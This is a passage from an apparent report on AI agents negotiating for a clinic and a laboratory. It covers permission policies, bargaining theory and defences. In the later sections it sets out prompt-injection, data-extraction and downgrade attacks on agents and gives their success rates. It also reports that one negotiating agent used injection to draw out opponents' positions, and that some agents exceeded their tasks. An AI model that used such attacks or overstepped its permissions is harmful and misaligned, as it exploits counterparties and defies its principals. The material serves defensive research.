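Each rule also depends on accurate labels. If someone forgets to mark a file as identifying patients, the ban on sending it has no effect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured this problem for software tools. A language model read the descriptions of 120 tools and labelled each by what it could do, such as spend money or delete something. In a simulation, "never" rules using these labels failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% that they should have let through. Referring the model's least confident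 labels to the user lowered misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. Yan did not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

### Models that write policies

Few managers will write Cedar themselves, so researchers have tried having language models do it. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) separates deciding what the requirements mean from writing the policy. A model first proposes a vocabulary of the people, items and actions that rules can mention. It then restates each requirement as a small condition, which a person or another model approves or rejects. Software combines the approved conditions into a target made of floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which are limits it must not exceed. A model then writes the policy, and a solver checks it against the target. If the solver finds a request that the policy handles wrongly,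 the model gets that request back with an instruction to tighten or loosen the rules.

The running example is a musician who shares an unreleased album. Her document allows band members to download tracks, but if the model's vocabulary has only a general role called "band member", members of any band will be able to download them. No later check can catch this error, because every later check uses the same vocabulary. The clinic would have the same problem with a role called "laboratory". AutoCedar also looks for gaps and contradictions. If it is unclear whether a document's list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to clarify. If some conditions can never hold together, the solver finds the smallest conflicting set.

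AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as a reference policy in 178 of 200 test cases (89%). When the same model wrote policies directly, they matched the reference in 132 (66%). A language model wrote the requirements for these cases from structured specifications, so they were clearer than most real documents. A second test used 316 access requests derived from three collections of real requirements, from healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. The directly written policies could express 253 and decided 109 correctly.

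AutoCedar starts from a finished document, but an agent often learns what it needs only as it works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write a new policy for each task and revise it along the way. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes permission to read emails and post messages. A solver checks whether the revised policy allows anything that the old one did not. If so, the revision needs approval, which also limits what injected instructions can achieve; otherwise, it takes effect at once. Only 6% of revisions in the tests needed approval. An organization can also add fixed rules that override the policy for any task, so the clinic could use one to ban the release of patient numbers.

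Other projects rely on more general checks. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) turns agents' instructions and written policies into Cedar, then checks that the result has correct syntax, a consistent vocabulary and no contradictory rules. *RAISE* (2026) trains models to write Cedar policies. Well-formed, consistent rules could still give the laboratory the whole patient file, so these checks cannot replace comparing the policy with what the principal wants.

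### A correct rule with the wrong meaning

AutoCedar's remaining errors show where that comparison can fail. Three of the 200 runs did not finish, and 19 produced a policy that differed from the reference. All 19 policies matched their approved targets, so the targets were wrong. In 16 of the 19, the target required the policy to allow requests that the reference refused. For the clinic, such an error would disclose something the manager wanted to keep private.

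Vatsa and colleagues try to prevent such mistakes by showing the reviewer one condition at a time, in plain English, beside the sentence it came from. They have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers, so nobody knows how many of the 19 errors a manager would have caught. Test cases are a useful second check, because someone who cannot judge a rule may still recognize a bad result.

A policy can also allow more than the task requires. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. Policies written for a single task, like Progent's, leave less room for this, though Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task can still produce an overly broad policy.

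### Wishes the principal cannot state

Elicitation assumes that principals have settled wishes to report, but often they don't. Yan asked 113 people what they would want an assistant to do in certain situations, then had them supervise a simulated assistant in the same situations. Participants who approved or refused every action themselves matched their earlier answers only 75% of the time, even though the whole session lasted about 11 minutes. Wu and colleagues likewise found that participants often granted too much or too little access.

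The usual remedy is to ask the principal about concrete cases instead of general principles, and to wait until a case arises if they cannot decide in advance. If they have no view yet, predictions based on similar people's choices can help. But waiting means more interruptions later, and predictions may substitute other people's preferences for the principal's own.

### Approval fatigue

People who get too many questions stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, prompts showed a command without explaining its effect. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. These habits also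 undermine systems that learn from past decisions, because the systems may record a click made out of fatigue as a preference.

Yan tested whether standing rules reduce the number of questions, as they are meant to. The simulated assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group of participants decided on every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model referred to them. A third wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The third group blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the first group and 54% in the second.

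The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote, which sent most decisions back to them as prompts. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, while the group that decided on everything approved 40%. Writing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time. Although Yan assigned some later recruits to the rule-writing group without randomizing, and the difference from the second group was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, the study gives reason to doubt that people will settle matters in advance just because a form lets them.

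Part of the remedy is to ask fewer questions and choose them by expected loss. Another part is to improve the prompts, which *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests should show whether an action can be undone. The clinic's manager could then answer "never" on releasing patient numbers, because a release can't be undone, and keep "ask" for actions where a mistake is easy to fix.

### Policies that go stale

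A policy can become wrong when patients withdraw consent, the trial gets a new sponsor, or the clinic joins a larger group with stricter rules. The simplest protection is an expiry date. AP2's one-hour mandates are an extreme example, and Progent's policies last only as long as the task. But if the clinic and the laboratory work together for years, frequent expiry means people have to answer the same questions repeatedly and will tire of them again.

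AutoCedar's remedy is more selective. It logs which conditions and checks came from each sentence of the requirements. When a reviewer finds a mistake, only the affected conditions go back for review, and the system writes a new policy and checks it against the whole revised target. In the album example, if the reviewer decides that "the producer" means only the producer of this album, one condition changes and the rest keep their approval. At present, AutoCedar can resume work only on the document it started with, so the clinic would have to enter a new consent rule as a correction to the old text, and someone would still have to notice that the rule had changed.

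## Negotiating a joint policy

The clinic's agent and the laboratory's agent must agree on security terms and a price to combine their two security policies into a joint policy. The clinic will want a higher price if it reveals more, so the agents search for terms and a price together, starting with the terms that neither policy forbids.

### Terms that both sides permit

The agents must choose the joint policy from the deals that both security policies permit. Suppose the laboratory has promised its participants that no outsider will see their names. The agents could consider four ways of counting the patients the two parties have in common.

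| Method | Clinic permits it | Laboratory permits it |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic sends its list to the laboratory | No | Yes |
| The laboratory sends its list to the clinic | Yes | No |
| Both send their lists to an outside company | No | No |
| Both lists stay hidden during the computation, and the laboratory learns only the total | Yes | Yes |

The first three methods are plain data sharing, and at least one side refuses each of them. The fourth uses secure multi-party computation or a trusted execution environment, and neither side has to relax its policy to allow it. The agents can therefore reach a deal only if they know that this technology exists. However, if the clinic's ban on sending patient files also covers encrypted files, it may block the fourth method.

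Software can intersect numerical limits directly, as Somoza's draft *Agent Trust Negotiation* does with the limits that agents declare. But someone has to see both policies to compute the full intersection, and a policy can itself be sensitive. If a clinic's policy has a special rule for HIV test results, anyone who sees it can infer that the clinic probably holds some.

### Credentials shown step by step

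In 2000, Winsborough, Seamons and Jones proposed automated trust negotiation for a similar problem. Two programs with no earlier relationship show each other credentials in stages, and each credential has a rule for what the other side must show first.

Suppose the laboratory asks the clinic for a count, and the clinic wants to see the trial sponsor's approval first. The laboratory shows that approval only to licensed clinics. The clinic's licence is public, so the clinic sends it. The laboratory replies with the approval, and the clinic agrees to the count, without either side having to publish its whole policy.

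The programs can follow an eager strategy, sending every credential as soon as its rule allows. This is simple but reveals more than the deal requires. Under a parsimonious strategy, they exchange requests until they find a sequence of credentials that would satisfy both sides, and only then send them. The requests still reveal what each side is looking for. Either strategy can deadlock, for example if the clinic will show its licence only after seeing the approval, and the laboratory will show the approval only after seeing the licence.

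Automated trust negotiation can establish whether two strangers qualify to deal with each other, but it uses rules that people wrote beforehand and does not set a price.

### Choosing a deal and a price

Several deals may be acceptable to both parties. Suppose the patients have consented to the laboratory learning which of them are in its trial, so the clinic's manager now treats releasing the matching names as a drawback instead of forbidding it. The agents can compare that deal with one that releases only the count. The figures in this comparison are invented.

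| Deal | Cost to the clinic | Worth to the laboratory | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only | £1,000 | £3,000 | £2,000 |
| Names | £4,000 | £5,000 | £1,000 |

The surplus is what the deal is worth to the laboratory minus what it costs the clinic. The names are worth £2,000 more to the laboratory than the count but cost the clinic £3,000 more, so the two parties have £1,000 more to share if they choose the count.

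Any price between £1,000 and £3,000 for the count would leave both better off than no deal. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, measured against what each would have without a deal. If no deal is worth zero to both, the product at price *p* is

(*p* − 1,000) × (3,000 − *p*).

This is largest at the midpoint, £2,000, where each side gains £1,000. The best price for the names would be £4,500, where each side would gain only £500, so both sides do better with the count.

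The Nash price changes if one side has an alternative. If another clinic offered an equally useful count for £2,400, the laboratory could gain £600 by buying there. It would then pay this clinic at most £2,400, and the Nash price would fall to £1,700. An agent can therefore improve its principal's position by looking for other offers.

The parties can also create surplus by trading concessions, which negotiators call log-rolling. Suppose a second monthly count is worth £500 to the laboratory and costs the clinic £200, while raising the minimum list size from 100 to 200 saves the clinic £300 and costs the laboratory £100. With the price fixed, each party would refuse the change that costs it money if that change were offered by itself, but if they agree to both, the clinic gains £100 and the laboratory gains £400.

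These calculations use both sides' true figures, which each side has reason to hide. Suppose the laboratory's agent reveals that the count is worth £3,000, while the clinic's agent hides its £1,000 cost and claims that £2,900 is its lowest price. The laboratory cannot tell that this is false, and would still gain £100 by accepting. The disclosure would cut the laboratory's gain from £1,000 to £100, and if the same price applied to monthly counts, the reduction would total £10,800 a year.

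### Why some worthwhile deals fail

The parties could instead give their figures to a trusted program that calculates the midpoint and announces only the price. But each party can work out the other's figure from the price. If the clinic entered £1,000 and the price is £2,000, the laboratory must have entered £3,000. Both parties also still have a reason to lie. If the clinic is honest and the laboratory enters £2,000 instead of £3,000, the price drops to £1,500. If both exaggerate too much, the program finds no price they would both accept, and they lose a deal that would have helped them both.

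The economists Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other procedure fully solves this problem under the following conditions:

- One seller and one buyer, both neutral towards risk, bargain over a single indivisible object.
- Each knows what the object is worth to them but knows only the probabilities for the other side, and the two values are independent.
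- Each value may fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Neither side takes part if, given its own value, it expects to lose by doing so.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, if both sides act in their own interest, no procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The proof covers every procedure, including long conversations with many offers. Any procedure can be replaced by an honest broker who asks both sides for their values and then plays their best strategies for them. The outcome is the same and neither side gains by lying to the broker, so it is enough to show that no such broker can guarantee trade in exactly those cases. This also limits what cryptography can add, because a secure computation can at best do what the honest broker does.

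The loss depends on how likely different buyer and seller values are. Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the parties traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, the expected gain would be 1/6. The best achievable procedure trades only when the buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4. A positive gap of size *x* has probability density 1 − *x*, so the expected gain is the integral of *x*(1 − *x*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of 1/6. The procedure misses seven in every sixteen worthwhile deals, all of them those with the least to gain.

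The midpoint program achieves this best result in an equilibrium, cited by Myerson and Satterthwaite, where both sides shade their figures. The seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 1/4 of the maximum possible value, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus 1/12 of that maximum. If the clinic's cost and the laboratory's value could each be anywhere up to £4,000, a clinic with a cost of £1,000 would ask for £1,667. A laboratory that valued the count at £3,000 would offer £2,333, and they would trade at £2,000. If the laboratory valued the count at only £1,900, it would offer £1,600 and the deal would fail, although it would have created £900 of surplus.

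This bears on a central claim in ARIA's thesis, that AI is collapsing "Coasean transaction costs", the effort of finding partners, agreeing terms and enforcing them. According to the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, people who can bargain without such costs will reach an efficient outcome whoever owns what at the start. Lecture notes from Ohio State University treat private information as a transaction cost that invalidates the theorem. Agents may make searching, messaging and drafting almost effortless, allowing many deals that are now too small to be worth a person's time. But agents in the example above would still lose 16% of the possible gains, even if they were perfectly loyal, because loyalty to a principal includes shading the principal's offer.

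The loss can disappear or shrink if one of the conditions does not hold. If everyone knows that a count costs the clinic less than £1,500 and is worth more than £2,500 to the laboratory, they can always trade at £2,000. Competition also reduces the loss, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Agents could increase competition by approaching many clinics at once, but only if the clinics' patients are equally useful to the laboratory. A subsidy would also work, but in the uniform example it would have to be at least 1/6, which equals the expected gain from trade.

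Shared ownership can also avoid this problem. In the Ohio State example, each side owns half of the object, and whoever reports the higher value buys the other half for a third of that value. Neither side knows beforehand whether it will buy or sell, so the temptation to overstate the value balances the temptation to understate it. This might suit two hospitals with joint rights in a dataset, but not the clinic, which already knows that it is the seller.

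According to the notes, the theorem assumes that neither side can prove its value. Attestation might prove that the instructions given to the laboratory's agent contain the figure £3,000, but the laboratory could have written a false figure.

### How language-model agents bargain

The theorem describes parties that bargain perfectly in their own interest. Language models often don't, and their instructions can make a large difference. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, led by MIT researchers, in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared instructions instead of models. Each agent faced all the others over a chair sale, a lease and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations in total. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites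 a later count of 182,812.

Agents with instructions emphasizing warmth reached agreement more often but claimed less value in the deals they made. Agents with dominant instructions claimed more value in their deals but created less for the two sides together. These are correlations, since participants chose their own instructions and the warm instructions may also have been better in other ways.

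The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their positions. The other agents' ratings of the experience placed it in the bottom 4%, which lowered its overall score. The agent with the best combined results first analyzed its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities, and kept this analysis private. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed.

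Instructions mattered less in Project Deal, the office marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining received about $6 more per item, mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay significantly less either. With only 69 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

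When terms are more complicated than price, agents need to find trades, such as the clinic allowing an extra count in return for a larger minimum list. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were given information about the other side's preferences in bargaining over several issues. The agents understood those preferences early and accurately, but often conceded what the other side valued without getting something they valued in return. Opening offers influenced the final agreements more than the parties' actual priorities did. Requiring agents to state what they wanted for each concession made individual moves look more strategic but did not make the agreements more efficient. A clinic's agent with this weakness might learn that the laboratory badly wants a second monthly count and grant it without asking for a larger list.

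*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studied price alone, in 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models. Each side had a secret price limit. Agents made binding offers through a separate software command, so nobody could mistake a figure mentioned in conversation for an offer. The most successful model had both the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of agreement. As a seller, it opened far above its cost and then made concessions to close the deal. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures as a buyer. These results are compatible with the finding that warmth helped in the MIT-led competition, because an agent can be friendly without lowering its demands.

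Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller open models. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the share of surplus the models captured but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for their results, restored the number of deals but reversed some of the gain in surplus. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. A developer who rewards agents mainly for closing deals could therefore train them to ignore their principals' limits.

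Liang and Xu compared AI agents with a theoretical benchmark of perfectly rational players. In 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, a buyer with private knowledge of demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before any losses from delay. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because only the buyer had private information. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 for the benchmark. Under assumptions that Liang and Xu call a stress test, this delay would destroy 21% to 34% of the possible surplus. The loss is probably much smaller for agents that can exchange offers in seconds.

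In Liang and Xu's study, the lowest tier of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagships. Ordinary code can prevent this by checking every offer against the principal's limit before the agent can accept it, as AP2's payment ceiling does for purchases. The check doesn't depend on the model's bargaining skill, but the limit must be correct.

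### Whether the stronger model wins

Limits in code stop the worst deals but leave a wide range of prices that a stronger negotiator could exploit. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer had one of five budgets, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. They compared unequal pairings with a baseline of DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, using 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Buyers with a weaker model paid about 1% to 2% more, while sellers with a weaker model received about 7% to 14% less. Average prices were above $1 million, so property dominates these percentages. The models are also old, and the weakest, GPT-3.5, was already far behind the best models of the time.

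A larger budget also led to worse bargaining. Buyers with more to spend tended to accept any price within their budget, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budget levels. Some agents revealed a generous budget, and the seller raised its price above retail. Someone who gives an agent a high spending limit may therefore pay more, even if the agent never exceeds it.

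Project Deal used newer models, real people and real goods. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

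The participants did not notice much difference. On a seven-point scale where four meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A principal with a weaker agent may therefore not know to complain or switch.

In Liang and Xu's experiments, a stronger model usually got a better price than a weaker one from the same company. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share of the surplus fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. Across companies, which company made the model predicted the split of the surplus better than the model's capability did. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's flagship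 is highly capable, but it was the weakest seller against other companies' flagships and kept 27% of the surplus. These tendencies could change with the next release, so a principal would have to test an agent in the role it will play.

The agents' patience had a much larger effect. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose from delay, and these figures explained 90% of the variation in surplus shares that the experiment's design produced. A principal can put any figure in its agent's instructions, regardless of its actual loss from delay. But in practice, the other side would have no reason to believe a claim of patience that an impatient principal could make just as easily.

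Once only the price is left to negotiate, the stronger agent's gain is the other side's loss. While other terms are still open, a stronger agent can gain without the other side losing. In Liang and Xu's study, efficiency rose from 91.0% with the lowest tier of models to 98.9% with the flagships. Suppose weak agents would have settled on releasing names, with £500 for each side. If the laboratory upgrades its agent, and the new agent proposes releasing the count instead and wins 60% of the £2,000 surplus, the clinic's share falls to 40%, but it receives £800, which is £300 more than before.

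A principal that wants to depend less on its agent's bargaining skill can insist on a simpler procedure. With a posted price, the agents have nothing to haggle over. With the midpoint program, each side enters one figure and the agents don't converse, so the stronger one can't pressure the other. Each side still has to decide how far to shade its figure from its true limit, but a person can choose or approve that figure beforehand.

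## Protecting an agent while it negotiates

A posted price or a midpoint program lets two parties trade without a conversation, but only after they agree on which data, method and safeguards the price covers. Agents will mostly settle these terms in ordinary language, which gives the counterparty a way to influence them. A language model receives its principal's instructions, its private notes and the other side's messages as one stream of text, with no formal boundary between instructions and data. The clinic's agent cannot ignore the laboratory's messages, because it needs them to learn what the laboratory wants.

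The laboratory's agent could harm the clinic in four ways. It could ask a reasonable-sounding question that draws out a private fact, such as the lowest price the clinic would accept. It could mislead the clinic's agent with a false claim, for instance that another clinic has offered the same count for less. It could hide a command in an attachment, which the clinic's agent might mistake for an instruction from its manager. Or it could steer the clinic towards weaker security terms than both sides can support, which security engineers call a downgrade attack. A defence against one of these may not stop the others. For example, a filter that removes every hidden command will still let false claims through.

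### False claims in an auction

Suppose two agents talk before they bid in a sealed-bid auction. The item is worth 30 to the first agent and 50 to the second. If both disclose their values honestly, the second can expect to win with a bid of 31. If the first claims a value of only 10, the second may bid 11, and the first can win with a bid of 12.

When the winner pays its own bid, a bidder wants to bid just enough to beat its rival, so a rival who pretends to value the good at very little can trick it into bidding low. Sealing the bids does not help, because the victim chooses its bid after hearing the lie. In this example, the seller also loses, receiving 12 instead of 31, and the good goes to someone who values it at 20 less.

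A sound auction format therefore cannot protect a bidder that believes a rival's lies. How often an agent would believe them depends on both its own model and its rival's. A stronger model might doubt claims it cannot check, but a stronger rival might also lie more convincingly.

### Leaks and manipulation in conversation

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested seven leading models of the time as personal assistants. Each assistant had to plan a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package for one of 12 invented users, with access to the user's emails, calendar, finances and medical history. A service provider's agent tried to extract private data from the assistant or push it into unwanted actions and purchases, always giving a reason that sounded relevant to the task. The table gives the results for travel planning.

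| Model | Attempts that extracted private data | Attempts at manipulation that worked | Parts of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

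The two models that leaked least also completed less of the plan than most of the others, so they may have leaked less partly because they did less. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to manipulation far less often than GPT-5 while completing nearly as much of the plan, so a capable agent need not be easy to manipulate.

Leaks are probably harder to prevent because the assistant has to share some information. An estate agent needs to know that a buyer wants a guest room, but not that her parents visit every month from Vancouver. In the insurance and property tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 gave away such unnecessary detail in 91% to 94% of attempts, and facts unrelated to the task in 58% to 72%. Attackers extracted health data in 96% of attempts in the insurance task and 50% in the property task. The clinic should expect a rate near the higher figure, because its whole conversation with the laboratory is about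 patients.

A language model generated the users and the attacks, GPT-5 judged the results, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The assistants also could not check what the provider's agent told them. An agent that could look up a trial in a public register, or verify the sponsor's signature, could guard against false claims without having to judge whether the other agent is honest. When a claim cannot be checked, such as one about a rival's offer, the safest course is to ignore it.

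### Injected instructions

Most research on attacks against agents concerns prompt injection, and much of it uses the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024). An agent carries out 97 tasks with simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts, and some of the data it reads contains an attacker's commands. The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. In 2024, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in about 48% of cases when the injected text correctly named the user and the model.

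Newer models resist these attacks much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark to teams of agents. Without any added defence, the attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 1.5% of cases. However, the attacks are not tailored to the model, and the researchers warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as proof of immunity.

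Attackers who can adjust their methods still succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% is a serious risk if the attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. A dishonest company whose agent negotiates with thousands of others could make many more attempts.

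### Downgrade attacks

Web security has a long history of downgrade attacks. When a browser connects to a website, they use a protocol called TLS to agree on an encryption method. The browser lists the methods it supports, and the server picks one. In the earliest versions, an attacker on the network could delete the strong methods from the list. The server then picked a weak one, and neither side could detect that the other supported a stronger one.

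In later versions, both sides finished by exchanging a check value computed from all the messages. If someone had altered the list, the values would not match. But the keys that protected the check came from the method the two sides had just chosen. In 2015, researchers described an attack called Logjam that exploited this. The attacker switched the connection to deliberately weak keys left over from old American export rules, then broke the keys and forged the check. The server signed its part of the key exchange, but the signature did not cover the choice of method. In TLS 1.3, published in 2018, the server signs the whole negotiation up to that point, including the browser's original list, with a long-term key that does not depend on the method chosen. TLS 1.3 also drops the weak methods.

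Before a clinic and a laboratory share any data, their agents could each sign a record of every proposal in the negotiation, starting with the methods each side said it supported. If a platform relaying their messages had deleted "secure multi-party computation" from the laboratory's list, the two records would differ. Signing only the final terms would not expose the tampering, because both sides did agree to those terms.

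Signatures do not help when the laboratory proposes the downgrade. Its agent may say that its software cannot run the secure computation and suggest exchanging hashed patient numbers for this one study. The record would be authentic, but the clinic's list would still be exposed. The clinic needs a minimum standard in its security policy, enforced by code that its agent cannot override during the conversation. Browser makers did much the same when they removed support for old versions of TLS. With such a minimum, the clinic will lose some honest partners who lack the software.

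### Filters and training

The simplest defences try to make the model notice or ignore attacks. Developers can mark which text comes from outsiders, repeat the user's request after that text, train the model on examples of attacks, or add a second model that screens incoming messages. In AgentDojo's original tests, marking and repetition did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed, but the screening model raised so many false alarms that GPT-4o completed considerably fewer. In a negotiation, a false alarm could mean rejecting an honest offer.

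*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences of these general types. Ten mainly target prompt injection, and the other two mainly target users who try to misuse a model. Most of the original evaluations had reported near-zero attack success rates, usually against a fixed set of known attacks. The paper instead used attacks that adapt. Software proposed an attack, scored the response, revised the most promising versions and tried again. More than 500 people also devised attacks in a competition.

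The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Marking and repetition had each held the attack success rate to as little as 1% in the fixed test, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against a specially trained model, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four screening models failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. In a subset of scenarios that both people and search software attempted, the software succeeded in 69% and the people, collectively, succeeded in all of them.

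These are worst-case figures. The attackers had large computing budgets, and their search software had access to a screening model's confidence, which the laboratory would not normally know. Nasr and colleagues still recommend such filters as one layer, because they stop careless attackers with little effort. The 2026 competition suggests that models have since become harder to fool, but none is impossible to fool. Other researchers have therefore worked on limiting what an agent can do once its model has been fooled.

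### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, introduced in 2025 and not among the 12 defences, is the best-known design of this kind. It uses two language models. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts what the program needs, but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each action against a security policy.

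Suppose the manager asks the clinic's agent to find out which identifier the laboratory uses, count the matches and return the total. The planning model writes those steps as a program before any model reads the laboratory's message. If the message contains an order to email the patient file, it may mislead the quarantined model, but the program has no step that sends a file, and the message cannot add one.

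This makes the agent less useful, because it must commit to a plan before it knows what it will find. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so these figures don't include any further losses from tasks that a policy would block.

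Protection can also fail between agents. Suppose the clinic's negotiating agent summarizes the laboratory's message and passes the summary to a second agent that handles records. The second agent treats whatever the first one sends as a trusted request, so a command hidden in the summary reaches its planning model. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving planner never reads. On their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The extra protection lowered performance on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points. Multi-CaMeL covers agents that take orders from one another within a single system. It does not cover the negotiation between the clinic's agent and the laboratory's,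 which is an exchange between equals, a case Peters-Gill and colleagues leave for future work.

CaMeL also has more trouble with false data than with false instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that change what the agent believes, for example by disguising part of a message so that the quarantined model extracts the wrong value. CaMeL reduced their success rate from 49.1% to 25.0% without policies, and to 23.1% with policies and ordinary data tracking. Only a strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, stopped every attack. For example, if a program sends the word "yes" only when a patient has a certain diagnosis, the word reveals what the record contains even though it is not copied from it. Writing complete policies for real workplaces remains difficult, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's plans use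 a form of Python, which makes indirect influence hard to analyze.

ROPE, a later design described in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), focuses on the most sensitive details of an action. It allows such a detail only if it comes from the user or another trusted source. With ROPE, the clinic's agent could never send a file to an address it found in the laboratory's message.

These designs are poorly suited to negotiation. A plan can include branches, such as accepting any price above £2,000 and otherwise making a counteroffer. The laboratory can then influence which branch the agent takes but cannot create a new one. That may be enough for haggling over a price, but not for handling a proposal from the laboratory that nobody had planned for, which is how useful trades often begin.

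### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of the following: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with outsiders. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should find another reliable check.

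A negotiating agent reads the counterparty's messages and replies to them, so it already has two of the properties. The clinic would have to keep the patient file away from it, which is easy if separate software does the counting. The clinic's lowest acceptable price is also private, but it is harder to withhold because an agent normally needs it to bargain. The clinic could give the agent only an opening price and a target, and let ordinary code check each proposed deal against the lowest acceptable price. The code must still cap the number of questions it answers. If the price is a whole number of pounds below £4,096, an agent under the laboratory's control could find it with 12 yes-or-no answers by halving the range each time.

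AgentDojo's tests give a rough idea of what restricting an agent can achieve. Attacks succeeded only 7.5% of the time when the agent had to choose its tools before reading any untrusted data. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack. Negotiation has the same problem, because an agent could leak a secret through the same channel it uses to send offers to the laboratory.

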